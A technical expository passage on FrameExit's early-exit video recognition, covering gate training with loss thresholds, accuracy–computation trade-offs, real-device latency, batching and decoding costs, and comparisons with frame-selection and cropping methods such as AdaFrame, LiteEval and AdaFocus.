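This arrangement avoids the problem of training a yes-or-no decision, because processing never stops early during training. All ten frames go through the backbone, all ten classifiers make predictions, and each gate's output remains a number between 0 and 1. If a small change to the weights raises that output from 0.80 to 0.81 when the target is 1, the loss falls from 0.223 to 0.211, so the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. The gates can therefore be trained like ordinary two-class classifiers, without reinforcement learning or the Gumbel-softmax relaxation.

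### How small the loss has to be

The threshold ε_t grows with the number of frames:

ε_t = β × exp(t/2)

β is a constant that the designer chooses before training the gates. Each additional frame multiplies the permitted loss by about 1.65, so by the tenth frame it is 90 times what it was at the first. Ghodrati and colleagues give two reasons for the increase. An early classifier has few frames to go on, so it should answer only when its loss is very low. The later classifiers mostly receive difficult videos, on which the loss tends to be high, and a strict threshold would almost never let those videos leave. These reasons support a rising threshold, but the exponential form is a design choice and does not follow from a calculation.

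For a video with one label, the threshold has a simple meaning. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so a loss of at most ε_t means a probability of at least exp(−ε_t). With β = 0.0001, the permitted loss at the first frame is 0.0001 × 1.65 = 0.000165, and the correct class needs a probability of about 0.9998. At the tenth frame the permitted loss is 0.0001 × 148.4 = 0.0148, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.985. These are the probabilities at which the pseudo-label becomes "stop" for different values of β:

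| β | Frame 1 | Frame 5 | Frame 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 0.9988 | 0.985 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.984 | 0.885 | 0.227 |

Ghodrati and colleagues used values of β from 0.000001 to 0.01. Most of the resulting thresholds are far stricter than the 0.8 or 0.9 common in confidence rules. But a confidence rule compares its threshold with the network's output on a new input, while FrameExit compares ε_t with losses on training videos. The classifiers have already learned from those videos, so their losses on them are unusually low.

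A laxer standard could fail altogether, as Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) point out for image networks in *OccamNets*. Each gate's training target is "exit" whenever its classifier is right, so if the classifier gets every training image right, the gate learns to let every image exit. *OccamNets* avoids this by no longer updating a gate's targets once its classifier reaches a set accuracy on the training data. FrameExit's tiny values of ε_t probably help with the same problem, because they still separate videos that the classifier has learned almost perfectly from those it has only learned well.

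At the other end of the range, the pseudo-label can be "stop" even when the classifier's answer is wrong. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, note that an answer is certain to be right if the correct class has a probability above one half. Below that, another class may rank higher. With β = 0.01, the ninth gate's target is "stop" once the correct class has a probability of about 0.41, so some of its training examples can teach it to stop on a wrong answer. With β = 0.0001, this cannot happen at any frame.

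### Trading accuracy for computation

Raising β relaxes every threshold, so more videos exit early. On HVU, FrameExit with a ResNet-50 backbone and β = 0.00001 had an mAP of 49.2% and used 18.7 GFLOPs per video, or about 4.5 frames. With β = 0.001, it used 8.6 GFLOPs, or about two frames, and mAP fell to 45.7%.

β does not correspond to any particular budget, however. The gate loss contains no term for the number of frames or operations. How often a classifier meets the threshold depends on how well it has fitted the training videos, and that varies with the backbone and the data. At the same β of 0.001 on HVU, a version with the backbone EfficientNet-b3 used 11.7 GFLOPs. EfficientNet-b3 needs only 1.8 GFLOPs per frame, so this version took about 6.5 frames on average, three times as many as the one with ResNet-50. The probabilities in the table don't carry over to HVU either, because its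 videos have many labels and the loss combines thousands of yes-or-no questions. A designer with a fixed budget has to train gates with several values of β and measure the cost of each.

β affects only the pseudo-labels, so changing it requires retraining the gates but not the backbone. An operator therefore cannot use β to reduce a running system's computation at busy times. Some later designs allow this, such as *AdaFocusV3* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2022), which stops when the entropy of its prediction falls below a threshold. Moving that threshold changes how much computation the model uses, without further training.

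Learned gates can be adjustable too. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an image recogniser that takes in a coarse view and then up to four close-ups. After each close-up, a small module trained on the true labels outputs a score for stopping, and the operator sets the score required to stop. On ImageNet, one setting kept 81.9% accuracy with an average of 2.45 close-ups. The module's training target is "stop" when the recogniser's answer is right and has a probability of at least 0.7. This matches FrameExit's rule with a constant ε of 0.36, which is much looser than most of FrameExit's thresholds. FrameExit's operator could in principle also move the cut-off on the gates' outputs, but Ghodrati and colleagues vary β instead.

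### What the gate has to infer

The pseudo-label depends on the loss, which can be calculated only when the correct label is known. That label is available during training but not when FrameExit runs on a new video, so the system cannot compare the loss with ε_t. Instead, the gate has to infer from the two summaries alone, without the classifier's probabilities, whether the classifier would have met the threshold.

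Ghodrati and colleagues call this training self-supervised because nobody has to mark the frame at which a video becomes recognisable, though every training video still needs a correct class label.

The approach assumes that features contain signs of an impending mistake. Corbière and colleagues provide some evidence for this from image recognition. They trained a small network to predict, from a classifier's features, the probability that the classifier had given to the correct class. FrameExit compares this same probability with its threshold to get a yes or no. In all their tests, the small network picked out wrong answers better than the classifier's own top probability did. A classifier can give a wrong answer a high probability, but the correct class must then have a low one. The tests used digits, small photographs and street scenes, so they support the assumption but don't measure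 how reliable FrameExit's gates are on video.

Each pseudo-label depends only on the loss at its own step, so it does not reflect what later frames would contribute. When the loss on a training video stays high throughout, every gate learns to continue, although the extra frames never lead to a right answer. FrameExit will then tend to process all ten frames for similar new videos. These are the futile inputs that Kubaty and colleagues describe, and they can be among the inputs that require the most computation in FrameExit.

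### Training in two stages

Ghodrati and colleagues define the overall objective as the equally weighted sum of the two losses, but they train the model in two stages. The first stage trains the backbone, which starts from weights learned on ImageNet, together with the ten classifiers for 35 epochs, or passes through the training videos. The second stage trains the gates for 10 epochs. Because the gates train separately, their loss cannot shift the backbone towards features that make stopping easier but recognition worse, so the equal weighting matters little.

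Separate training makes the task simpler because the classifiers' losses, and therefore the pseudo-labels, have settled before the gates begin to learn. *Jointly-Learned Exit and Inference for a Dynamic Neural Network* (Regol, Chataoui and Coates, 2023) criticises this approach in early-exit networks generally, because it leaves the mismatch between training and use described earlier. For example, FrameExit's tenth classifier is trained on both easy and hard videos, but in use it classifies almost only hard ones.

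Regol and colleagues instead train the gates and classifiers together on top of a fixed backbone. They weight each classifier's loss by the probability that the input leaves at that exit, and add a penalty for the computation used. Each classifier therefore learns mainly from the inputs it is likely to classify. They report a better balance of accuracy and computation than earlier training methods that work with any architecture. They also found that training everything together directly was unstable and slow, so they reformulated the exit probabilities. FrameExit avoids this difficulty by training in two stages, but its classifiers do not specialise in the inputs that leave at their exits.

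### Comparison with learned frame selection

Before FrameExit, most methods for efficient video recognition tried to find the most informative frames. *AdaFrame* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) uses two image networks to do this. A light one, MobileNetV2, scans 16 small frames from across the video to form a rough overview. A heavy one, ResNet-101, processes the selected frames. A module with a memory combines the overview with the frames processed so far and outputs the position of the next frame, which can be anywhere in the video.

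No one has labelled which frames are informative, so AdaFrame uses reinforcement learning to choose them. The reward for a new frame is the amount by which it raises the margin between the probability of the correct class and that of the most probable wrong class above its previous best, or zero if it doesn't. If the margins after four frames are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, the rewards for the last three are 0.3, 0 and 0.2. Another module learns to predict future rewards, and the system stops when the prediction has repeatedly fallen well below its earlier peak. Wu and colleagues kept this stopping rule separate from frame selection because learning both together made training difficult.

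FrameExit has no selection module to train, so it needs no reward function and no overview of the video. A single network does the recognition, and the gates reuse its features. Ghodrati and colleagues argue that the additional network in selection methods uses extra computation and memory, and that the frames it selects as informative may not be the ones that help the recogniser. *MistExit* still uses reinforcement learning, with a reward function to guide its exit policy. That policy also decides whether the step was correct, whereas in FrameExit the gate only ends the computation and the classifier supplies the answer.

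FrameExit's simpler design gives up the ability to search. In a 167-second video, the first nine frames are about 21 seconds apart, so a decisive event lasting two seconds will probably fall between them. AdaFrame could in principle jump to the right moment if its 16-frame overview contained some hint of where to look. FrameExit can only continue through its fixed list, which ends with a tenth frame at about 10 seconds.

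## How much computation does FrameExit save, and does a device run faster?

The 2021 experiments by Ghodrati and colleagues used three labelled video datasets. ActivityNet has 10,024 training videos and 4,926 test videos. Mini-Kinetics covers 200 classes from Kinetics, with 121,215 training clips and 9,867 test clips, each about 10 seconds long. HVU has 476,000 training clips and 31,000 test clips, which average 8.5 seconds, and its 3,142 classes cover objects, scenes, attributes, events and concepts as well as actions.

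ActivityNet's videos are much longer, but reports of their average length differ. Ghodrati and colleagues give 167 seconds. *OCSampler* (2022), which presents a rival recogniser, gives 117 seconds and lists 167 as the average for another dataset, FCVID. Running ResNet-50 on every frame would take about 12,000 GFLOPs per video at 117 seconds, compared with 17,000 at 167 seconds.

Mini-Kinetics is scored by accuracy, the share of clips whose top-ranked class is correct. ActivityNet and HVU are scored by mean average precision (mAP). For each class, all the videos are ranked by the probability the network gave that class. At each video that belongs to the class, precision is the share of videos ranked so far, including that one, that belong to the class. The mean of these shares is the average precision for the class, and the mean over all classes is the mAP. For example, if the only three windsurfing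 videos rank 1st, 2nd and 5th, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision for windsurfing is 0.87.

### Savings with three backbones

Ghodrati and colleagues trained FrameExit with three backbones and compared each version with one that always ran all ten steps. A step is one frame for ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b3, and one 13-frame snippet for X3D-S. The average number of steps is the average computation divided by the computation for one step. With ResNet-50, FrameExit averages 26.1 GFLOPs and each frame takes 4.12 GFLOPs, so it processes about 6.3 frames on average. The last column gives the full-to-average ratio, which is the computation for all ten steps divided by the average computation with exits.

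| Backbone and dataset | All ten steps | With exits | Average steps | Full-to-average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ActivityNet | 77.3% at 41.2 GFLOPs | 76.1% at 26.1 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, Mini-Kinetics | 73.3% at 41.2 | 72.8% at 19.7 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| EfficientNet-b3, ActivityNet | 81.1% at 18.0 | 80.0% at 11.4 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| EfficientNet-b3, Mini-Kinetics | 75.9% at 18.0 | 75.3% at 7.8 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
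| X3D-S, ActivityNet | 87.4% at 19.6 | 86.0% at 9.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The exits cut computation by 37% to 57% and lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.4 points. The short clips in Mini-Kinetics needed fewer frames than the long videos in ActivityNet.

The closest competing method in 2021 was AR-Net, which processes some frames at lower resolution. With ResNet backbones, AR-Net scored 73.8% on ActivityNet at 33.5 GFLOPs and 71.7% on Mini-Kinetics at 32.0 GFLOPs. With EfficientNet backbones, it scored 79.7% on ActivityNet at 15.3 GFLOPs and 74.8% on Mini-Kinetics at 16.3 GFLOPs. FrameExit scored slightly higher than this EfficientNet version, with 1.3 times less computation on ActivityNet and 2.1 times less on Mini-Kinetics. The paper also reports savings of up to 5 times, but these larger factors come from comparisons with older systems such as AdaFrame and LiteEval, which used the heavier ResNet-101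 for recognition.

The choice of backbone mattered more than the exits. On ActivityNet, EfficientNet-b3 processing all ten frames without early exits used less computation and was more accurate than FrameExit with ResNet-50. X3D-S raised the score further, but *OCSampler* lists that version among models pretrained on Kinetics, and pretraining on videos of human actions would explain part of its lead. Exits still helped with each backbone, so an engineer can choose an efficient backbone first and then add exits.

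On HVU, a baseline that ran ResNet-50 on ten evenly spaced frames and averaged the predictions scored 44.7% at 41.2 GFLOPs. FrameExit scored 45.7% with about a fifth of the computation (8.6 GFLOPs). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exits, because FrameExit also pooled features instead of predictions, and Ghodrati and colleagues list no ten-step FrameExit for comparison. The version that used the least computation, EfficientNet-b3 with β = 0.01, scored 46.1% at 5.7 GFLOPs, or about 3.2 frames. Two networks that process time and space together scored 35.4% and 39.6%, and needed around 40 GFLOPs for a single clip. HVU suits FrameExit well, since 63% of its classes are objects or scenes, which one frame can show.

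### Where the gain comes from

An ablation replaces one part of a system and measures what changes. In the ActivityNet ablations mentioned earlier, pooling predictions instead of features lowered FrameExit's score by 8.3 points. FrameExit led AR-Net by 2.3 points with the same family of backbones, so without feature pooling it would have been six points behind.

The order of the frames made a smaller difference. Playing order scored 2.4 points lower than FrameExit's order. Random order, used in both training and testing, scored 74.4% at 25.0 GFLOPs, which is 1.7 points lower than FrameExit's order with slightly less computation.

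To measure the value of stopping adaptively, Ghodrati and colleagues compared FrameExit with a version that processed the same number of frames for every video:

| Average frames per video | Same number for every video | FrameExit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.8% | 67.5% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 70.1% |
| 6 | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 75.2% | 76.4% |

FrameExit's advantage over using a fixed number of frames shrinks from 6.7 points at an average of three frames to 1.2 at seven. When there are few frames, it matters a great deal which videos get them, while at seven frames most videos already have enough. Adaptive stopping saves about one frame per video. FrameExit with an average of three frames matches the fixed version with four, and with six it beats the fixed version with seven. Cutting every video from ten frames to six lowers the score by 3.3 points, while cutting the average to six lowers it by 1.5.

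Even this may overstate the benefit of adaptive stopping, because a system that always processes four frames can space them evenly. FrameExit's frame count isn't set in advance, and its first four frames (5, 1, 10 and 3 of ten) leave most of the second half of the video uncovered. *OCSampler* compared the two ways of choosing frames using the same classifier. With four frames, even spacing scored 72.6% and FrameExit's order scored 70.4%. With two frames, the scores were 65.5% and 62.2%, and with six they were level. The 72.6% is also higher than the 70.1% FrameExit reached with an average of four frames. That comparison is rough because the two papers used separately trained classifiers, but it suggests that a well-designed fixed system would close part of the gap.

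Raising FrameExit's limit from ten frames to 16 increased average computation from 26.1 to 35.1 GFLOPs without improving accuracy, because videos that had not satisfied any gate by the tenth frame then ran for up to six more.

### When the gates stop

Ghodrati and colleagues checked the timing of the gates. They grouped the test videos by the exit each had taken, then ran all ten classifiers on every group. For videos that left at the fifth exit, for example, the earlier classifiers were much less accurate than the fifth and the later ones were hardly better, so the gate had stopped at about the right point.

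The matrix also explains why, in use, videos that exit later are more likely to be misclassified, even though the later classifiers have more frames to work with. The easy videos have already exited by then. Because the matrix averages over each group, it doesn't show how often a gate stops one video too soon and holds another too long.

Videos with a distinctive object or setting tend to exit early. Riding bumper cars, playing the accordion and playing pool all needed few frames and had high average precision. Javelin throwing and trimming branches needed more frames, because the action becomes clear only over several of them.

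### From operations to milliseconds

In their supplement, Ghodrati and colleagues timed the ResNet-50 version on an Nvidia GTX 1080Ti graphics card. It took 15.8 milliseconds per video at 41.2 GFLOPs, 10.9 milliseconds at 26.1 GFLOPs and 4.8 milliseconds at 12.3 GFLOPs. From the first setting to the second, computation fell by a factor of 1.58 and time by a factor of 1.45. From the first to the third, the factors were 3.35 and 3.29. On this evidence, most of the saving in computation carried over to running time. The supplement doesn't give the batch size (the number of videos processed together) or the time taken to read the video file.

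FrameExit did less well in an outside test. *OCSampler* measured how many ActivityNet videos several recognisers could process per second on a TITAN Xp, a card of the same generation. FrameExit processed 19.1, or about 52 milliseconds per video. AdaFocus, which examines a small region of each frame closely, processed 44.9 with almost the same computation (26.6 GFLOPs). AR-Net processed 23.1 with more computation than FrameExit. The OCSampler method itself reached 123.9 at 21.7 GFLOPs, which the paper attributes to choosing all its frames in a single decision. These results need some caution because they come from a competing method's paper, and FrameExit's 52 milliseconds is about five times the 10.9 from the other test, which suggests that the two tests timed different things. Still, within this test, AdaFocus ran more than twice as fast as FrameExit with nearly equal GFLOPs.

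Other video recognisers also show a gap between the computation they save and the speed they gain. *Adaptive Focus for Efficient Video Recognition* (2021) reports that one version of AdaFocus needed 1.49 times fewer operations than its baseline, but its latency on a laptop processor was only 1.31 times lower and its throughput on a graphics card about 1.37 times higher.

Qualcomm demonstrated FrameExit on a handheld device at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022. The NeurIPS programme entry describes an average fourfold reduction in compute and latency on HVU "at comparable accuracy". Qualcomm's *NeurIPS 2022* (2022), a company blog post, reports a reduction of up to five times compared with other methods. Neither source gives times in milliseconds or identifies the baseline, so the figures may include gains from better pooling as well as from the exits. To run the published network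 in the demonstration, Qualcomm also quantised it and wrote a new compiler stack for networks whose path depends on the input.

### One frame at a time

A graphics processor works best when it has many frames to process at once. A static recogniser can pick its ten frames in advance and send them through the backbone together, while FrameExit has to wait for each gate's decision before starting on the next frame. Every pass through the backbone has a fixed overhead, because the processor launches many small programs, called kernels, to carry out the layers. According to *CalexNet* (2025), which adds exits to an 18-layer ResNet, each launch takes about 8 microseconds on an Nvidia A10G, and these launches dominate the running time when images arrive one by one. The paper estimates the time per input in a batch of N as

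time per input ≈ L/N + C

where L is the launch overhead of one pass and C is the time for the arithmetic on one input.

Under this formula, a static system that processes ten frames in a single batch takes L + 10C, while FrameExit takes 6.3 × (L + C) to process 6.3 frames in sequence. The exits save time only if L is less than about 0.7C. If L and C were both 1 millisecond, the static system would take 11 milliseconds and FrameExit 12.6, despite doing 37% less arithmetic. If L were instead 0.1 milliseconds, the static system would take 10.1 milliseconds and FrameExit 6.9. Small, efficient backbones are the most likely to lose the time savings, because they do little arithmetic per launch.

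The supplement's timings are 1.6 to 1.7 milliseconds per frame at all three settings. This is consistent with a small overhead, but it could also mean that the ten-frame baseline processed its frames one at a time, in which case it would have lost the static system's advantage of processing them together.

### Batches with different stopping points

Servers usually combine requests from many users into batches, and a batch finishes only when its slowest input does. *Apparate* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a batch as moving through the model in lockstep. If a tenth of all videos need all ten frames, a batch of 32 has a 96.6% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.9^32).

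The most recent measurements come from language models. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) studied models that run each token through the same layers up to eight times and stop early on easy tokens. In one of them, a token took 2.8 passes on average, but a batch of 32 sequences took 4.4. When compared at 4.4 passes, a model without a stopping mechanism was almost as good.

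Letting finished inputs leave the batch doesn't necessarily help, because the processor also spends time fetching the model's weights from memory. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that one generation step of a language model with 70 billion parameters took 25.4 milliseconds for 16 requests and 28.1 for 47, so nearly tripling the requests added only about 10% to the time. If even one token in the batch continues to the deeper layers, the processor still has to fetch their weights. With 90% of tokens leaving a quarter of the way through, a request on its own would run 3.1 times as fast, but skipping the deeper layers separately for each token in a batch made generation at most 7% faster. DREX instead holds the continuing tokens and runs the deeper layers on several steps' worth of them together. In tests that set the exit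 rate artificially, this made generation about 2.2 times as fast.

FrameExit should be easier to batch than these models. All its steps use the same backbone, and only the small classifiers and gates differ. When one video finishes, a server can therefore replace it in the batch with a frame from another video, whatever step that video has reached. The backbone would then run on full batches and still skip the frames left over when a video exits early. Scheduling would be more complicated, and the 2021 experiments did not include this method.

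Apparate, a system by Dai and colleagues for serving models with exits, sends out an answer as soon as an exit is confident but still runs every input to the end. The remaining layers provide a continuous check on whether the early answers were right. Median response times for vision models fell by 40.5% to 91.5%, but the system saved no computation. Dai and colleagues also found that unused exits add time. In BranchyNet, inputs that never left early took 22% longer than in the plain network. *UniExit* (2026) reports that running the intermediate exits adds substantial computation, and it avoids much of this by choosing an exit first and skipping the others. FrameExit's exits are small enough to add little arithmetic, though each one still adds kernel launches and a decision.

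### Software built for fixed networks

Compilers make a network faster by merging operations and planning memory use, which is simplest when the sequence of operations never changes. Niu, Agrawal and Ren (2024) found in *SoD²* that software for running networks on phones typically handled a branch by executing every possible path and discarding the unneeded results, so an early exit saved no computation. When the input size changed, the software either reserved memory for the largest case or prepared the network again. On a Samsung Galaxy S21, one object detector took 102 milliseconds to run on the graphics processor and more than 30 seconds to prepare. With their own compiler, designed for changing networks, networks ran 1.7 to 3.9 times as fast as with four existing systems.

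Software support for conditional operations was still limited in 2026. *HASTE* (2026), which compresses image networks differently for each input, estimates its speed-up from the operation count because standard frameworks lack native support for such operations. Fernandez, Valdes and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI*, could not export a network and its exit rule as one file in ONNX, a common format for moving models between systems, so they split the network into a chain of smaller models and used an ordinary program to check after each one whether to run the next.

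At each step, FrameExit runs the same fixed computation on one frame, followed by a small classifier and gate. A compiler can therefore optimise the backbone as a static network, and a simple loop can decide whether to run it again. The fixed frame size also avoids the long preparation times reported in *SoD²*. But running the backbone separately on each frame means fetching its weights each time, whereas a batch of ten frames could share one fetch. *HASTE* identifies memory traffic as a key bottleneck on embedded hardware.

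### Decoding the video

GFLOPs also leave out the work of decompressing the video. Most compressed frames record only what changed since an earlier frame, so a decoder has to start from the last complete frame and work forward. *CoDecide* (Shah, Moeslund and Nasrollahi, 2026) measured this on video with one complete frame in every 250. Reaching the last of the 250 frames took about 45 times as long as reaching the first one that depends on the complete frame.

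Decoding takes a larger share of processing time as recognition needs less computation. Shah and colleagues ran an object detector on surveillance footage from two datasets. Decoding took 9.6% and 7.4% of the processing time when the detector ran on every frame, and 78.5% and 86.0% when the detector ran only on selected frames but decoding was unchanged. Running the detector less often made the system 8.1 and 11.5 times as fast, and avoiding unnecessary decoding as well made it 15.1 and 24 times as fast.

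Decoding time similarly limits FrameExit's speedup. If decoding a video takes as long as running the backbone on ten frames, then cutting the backbone's work from ten frames to 6.3 makes the whole process only about 1.2 times as fast, compared with 1.6 times if decoding took no time. *Enabling Disaggregated Multi-Stage MLLM Inference via GPU-Internal Scheduling and Resource Sharing* (2025) reports that decoding is often the largest part of the total delay in models that answer questions about video, and that the usual serving software decodes on the CPU by default.

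Because of the order in which FrameExit takes frames, stopping early may not reduce decoding. A 10-second clip at 25 frames a second has 250 frames, which may all belong to one group. FrameExit takes the last frame third, so a clip that needs three frames must then be decoded in full, and stopping at three instead of ten saves no decoding. In a video several minutes long, the sampled frames usually fall in different groups, so stopping early can avoid decoding the remaining groups. However, *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) found that jumping around a file stalls the dedicated decoding hardware on graphics cards. Shrinking the frames during decoding saves little time, because resizing accounts for only about 5% of decoding time.

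### Hardware sized for the longest run

Early exit doesn't make the model smaller. Fernandez and colleagues measured a 152-layer ResNet at 233.2 megabytes without exits and 233.6 megabytes with one exit. Storing its weights as 8-bit numbers reduced it to about 59 megabytes. A device that runs FrameExit needs enough memory for the full backbone, even if it processes only a few frames of most videos.

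The device must also be fast enough for videos that don't exit early. At the supplement's timings, a graphics card could process about 92 videos a second at the average of 10.9 milliseconds each, but only about 63 if none exited early and each took 15.8. An operator who must answer every request by a deadline has to plan for 63. The exits then save electricity and free the card for other work between hard videos, but they don't let the operator buy a slower card. An operator who plans for 92 is relying on the mix of easy and hard videos to stay the same.

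## What else can a video recogniser skip?

FrameExit saves computation only by stopping before the end of a fixed list of frames. Other video recognisers choose frames by their content, use a smaller network for less informative frames, shrink or crop the frames, or skip parts of the network itself. Many need a second network, which uses less computation, to make these choices.

### Choosing clips and frames

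A long sports video may include interviews and shots of the scoreboard. Processing them wastes computation and can lower accuracy, because a recogniser that averages its predictions over the whole video gives these clips as much weight as clips of the game.

*SCSampler* (Korbar, Tran and Torresani, 2019) uses small networks to score every clip, a run of adjacent frames lasting a few seconds at most, before recognition begins. A large recogniser then processes only the ten highest-scoring clips, and the system averages its predictions.

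Scoring has to take very little computation because it covers the whole video, so SCSampler avoids decoding the frames. A compressed video file already records how parts of the picture move between frames and what else changes. Two 18-layer ResNets score each clip from these records, and another network scores the soundtrack. The best combination took eight clips from the visual ranking and two from the audio ranking.

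Korbar and colleagues tried two ways of training the scorers. In the first, they trained a small network to name the action and used its highest class probability as the score, assuming that an irrelevant clip produces weak predictions for every class. In the second, they compared pairs of clips from the same training video and trained the network to prefer the clip on which the large recogniser gave the correct class a higher probability. On a reduced version of Sports1M, a collection of sports videos, the visual scorer did much better with the first method (73.1% final accuracy against 64.8%), while the audio scorer did slightly better with the second (67.8% against 66.4%).

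Videos in the full Sports1M collection last 5 minutes and 36 seconds on average. Running the best recogniser on every clip in the test set took 14 days on 32 graphics cards and gave 77.0% accuracy. With SCSampler, it took 0.9 days and gave 84.0%. Processing ten evenly spaced clips per video took 0.5 days and gave 75.8%, so SCSampler's scoring nearly doubled the running time but added about eight percentage points. On the 10-second clips of Kinetics, which contain less irrelevant material, SCSampler gained only 1.4 points over processing everything.

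AdaFrame picks its frames one at a time during recognition, guided by a preview of 16 small frames. The preview takes 1.32 GFLOPs, about a sixth of what ResNet-101 needs for one full-size frame. Wu and colleagues found that the preview raised mAP from 77.9% to 80.2% on FCVID, a collection of web videos in 239 classes. In 42.8% of those videos, AdaFrame went back to an earlier point at least once. On ActivityNet, it averaged 8.65 frames per video and was slightly more accurate than processing one frame per second throughout. It also used 63.3% less computation than a baseline with 25 frames.

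Wu and colleagues also tried stopping AdaFrame when the entropy of its prediction was low. The entropy stayed high in the early steps and dropped to almost nothing in the last few, so changing the threshold gave little control over when AdaFrame stopped. One likely cause is that AdaFrame's classification loss covers only the prediction at the last step, so nothing in training makes the earlier predictions usable. FrameExit avoids this by training a classifier at every step.

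### Cheaper processing for dull frames

*LiteEval* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) passes every frame through a small network, and a gate then determines whether the frame also goes through a large one. The small network is MobileNetV2 on half-size frames, and the large one is ResNet-101 on full-size frames. They take 0.08 and 7.82 GFLOPs per frame, so running the small network first adds only about 1% to the computation of the large one.

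Two memory modules accumulate features over time, one from the small network and one from the large network. When the gate skips the large network, the system copies the small network's memory into part of the large network's memory, so that the prediction still reflects the current frame. Without this copying, mAP on FCVID fell from 80.0% to 65.7%.

The gate learns through the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, together with a penalty on the amount of computation:

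penalty = λ × (share of frames sent to the large network − γ)²

Here γ is the target share, set to 5% in the main experiments, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Setting a target gives the designer more direct control over computation than setting β in FrameExit, because β affects computation only through the classifiers' losses.

On ActivityNet, LiteEval scored 72.7% using 95.1 GFLOPs, while a baseline that used 25 evenly spaced frames scored 70.0% using 195.5 GFLOPs. When Wu and colleagues trained the gate by reinforcement learning instead, the system scored 65.2% and used 269.3 GFLOPs, more than the baseline. LiteEval also works on live video, because the gate uses only the current and earlier frames.

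AR-Net adds intermediate choices. For each frame, a small policy network selects full resolution, a lower resolution or no further processing. Halving an image's width and height cuts ResNet-101's computation by 74%, according to the LiteEval paper. In the examples in *AR-Net* (2020), the system uses full resolution for the most informative frames, such as those of fencers in action, and either lowers the resolution of blurred and irrelevant frames or skips them. Once its prediction is confident, AR-Net stops using full resolution even if informative content appears again. This resembles a gradual early exit, in which later frames take less computation but the system still goes through them. AR-Net needs extra memory because it uses ResNets of different sizes for different resolutions.

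### Cropping each frame

Even an informative frame may contain only a small area that matters, such as the hands of someone playing an instrument. AdaFocus runs a small network on each whole frame, and a policy network uses its features to place a square patch. A large network then processes only the patch. Processing a patch of 96 by 96 pixels takes about 18% of the computation needed for a 224 by 224 frame. The classifier uses features from both the small and large networks, so the small network contributes to recognition as well as to placing the patch.

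The first version of AdaFocus chose the patch from a fixed set of candidate positions. Because this choice is discrete, training took three stages, one of them reinforcement learning. *AdaFocus V2* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed positions with continuous coordinates. A patch can then lie between the pixels of the original frame, and each of its pixels is a weighted average of the four nearest original ones. In one dimension, for example, a point 0.3 of the way from a pixel of brightness 100 to one of brightness 200 has brightness 130. Moving the patch so that the point is 0.4 of the way across changes its brightness to 140. The loss therefore changes smoothly as the patch moves, so its gradient can be used to train the policy network to choose better positions.

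*Uni-AdaFocus* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that straightforward training with this idea alone reached only 69.4% on ActivityNet. Giving each of the two feature networks its own classification loss raised the score to 72.5%. Also training on randomly placed patches raised it to 74.8%, and then preventing the policy network's gradients from altering the small network raised it to 78.7%. Training the second version of AdaFocus took about half as long as training the first.

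AdaFocusV3 (2022) crops in time as well as space. It cuts small blocks out of the video and processes them one after another until its prediction is reliable enough.

Uni-AdaFocus makes three further changes:

- The policy network learns from the small network's features instead of from pixels. A change in four neighbouring pixels gives little indication of whether a patch has moved closer to, say, a dog.
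- Patches can vary in height and width. Some single point in a feature map will always give a low loss, so training would shrink every patch towards that point. A penalty on small patches prevents this.
- The policy network also selects frames. It gives each of 48 evenly spaced frames a weight, based on a preview of 16 frames, and the large network processes patches from 16 selected frames.

The frame weights can be trained without reinforcement learning because the expected loss changes smoothly with them, even though each frame is either drawn or not. Suppose three frames have losses of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected loss of a single draw is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.80. Moving 0.1 of the weight from the third frame to the first lowers it to 0.62, so gradient descent shifts weight towards the first frame. For later draws, the calculation sets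 the weights of frames already drawn to zero and rescales the rest.

Like AdaFocusV3, Uni-AdaFocus uses entropy to decide when to exit early. After training, Wang and colleagues search for the thresholds, one for each step, that give the highest accuracy within an average computation budget.

### Skipping layers and channels

Some video networks use 3D convolutions, which combine each frame with its neighbours in time. They can detect motion but need much more computation than 2D convolutions, which work on one frame at a time. In *2D or not 2D?*, Li, Wu and colleagues present Ada3D, which reduces this computation separately for each clip. Before recognition, a small selection network selects which frames to keep and which of the large network's five 3D stages to run in 3D. The other stages run in 2D, using only the middle slice of each filter.

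The selection network learns by reinforcement learning. If the final answer is wrong, both decisions receive the same negative reward. If it is right, the reward is 1 minus the share of frames used for the frame decision, and 1 minus the square of the share of stages used for the stage decision. A correct answer that used 6 of 8 frames and 3 of 5 stages therefore gives rewards of 0.25 and 0.64. Li and colleagues then trained both networks together, so that the large one could adapt to missing frames and stages.

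On ActivityNet, Ada3D matched the full network's score of 82.6% while reducing computation from 58.6 to 42.2 GFLOPs per clip. Random choices that used about the same computation still scored 81.1% after the large network had adapted to them, so fitting the choices to each clip added 1.5 points. Combining Ada3D with AdaFrame, which selects between clips, reduced the average number of clips used per video from 10 to 7.4 with no loss of accuracy.

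*Stop or Forward* introduces SoF-Net, which needs no separate selection network. It processes frames in playing order and can stop processing a frame after any of five stages of a ResNet-50. At each stage, a small module with a memory decides whether to continue. Training uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, a penalty for computation, and pseudo-labels like FrameExit's. The pseudo-label is "continue" if the next stage's classifier gives the correct class a higher probability than the current stage's classifier does. These labels therefore reflect whether further processing helps, whereas FrameExit's reflect only the loss at the current step.

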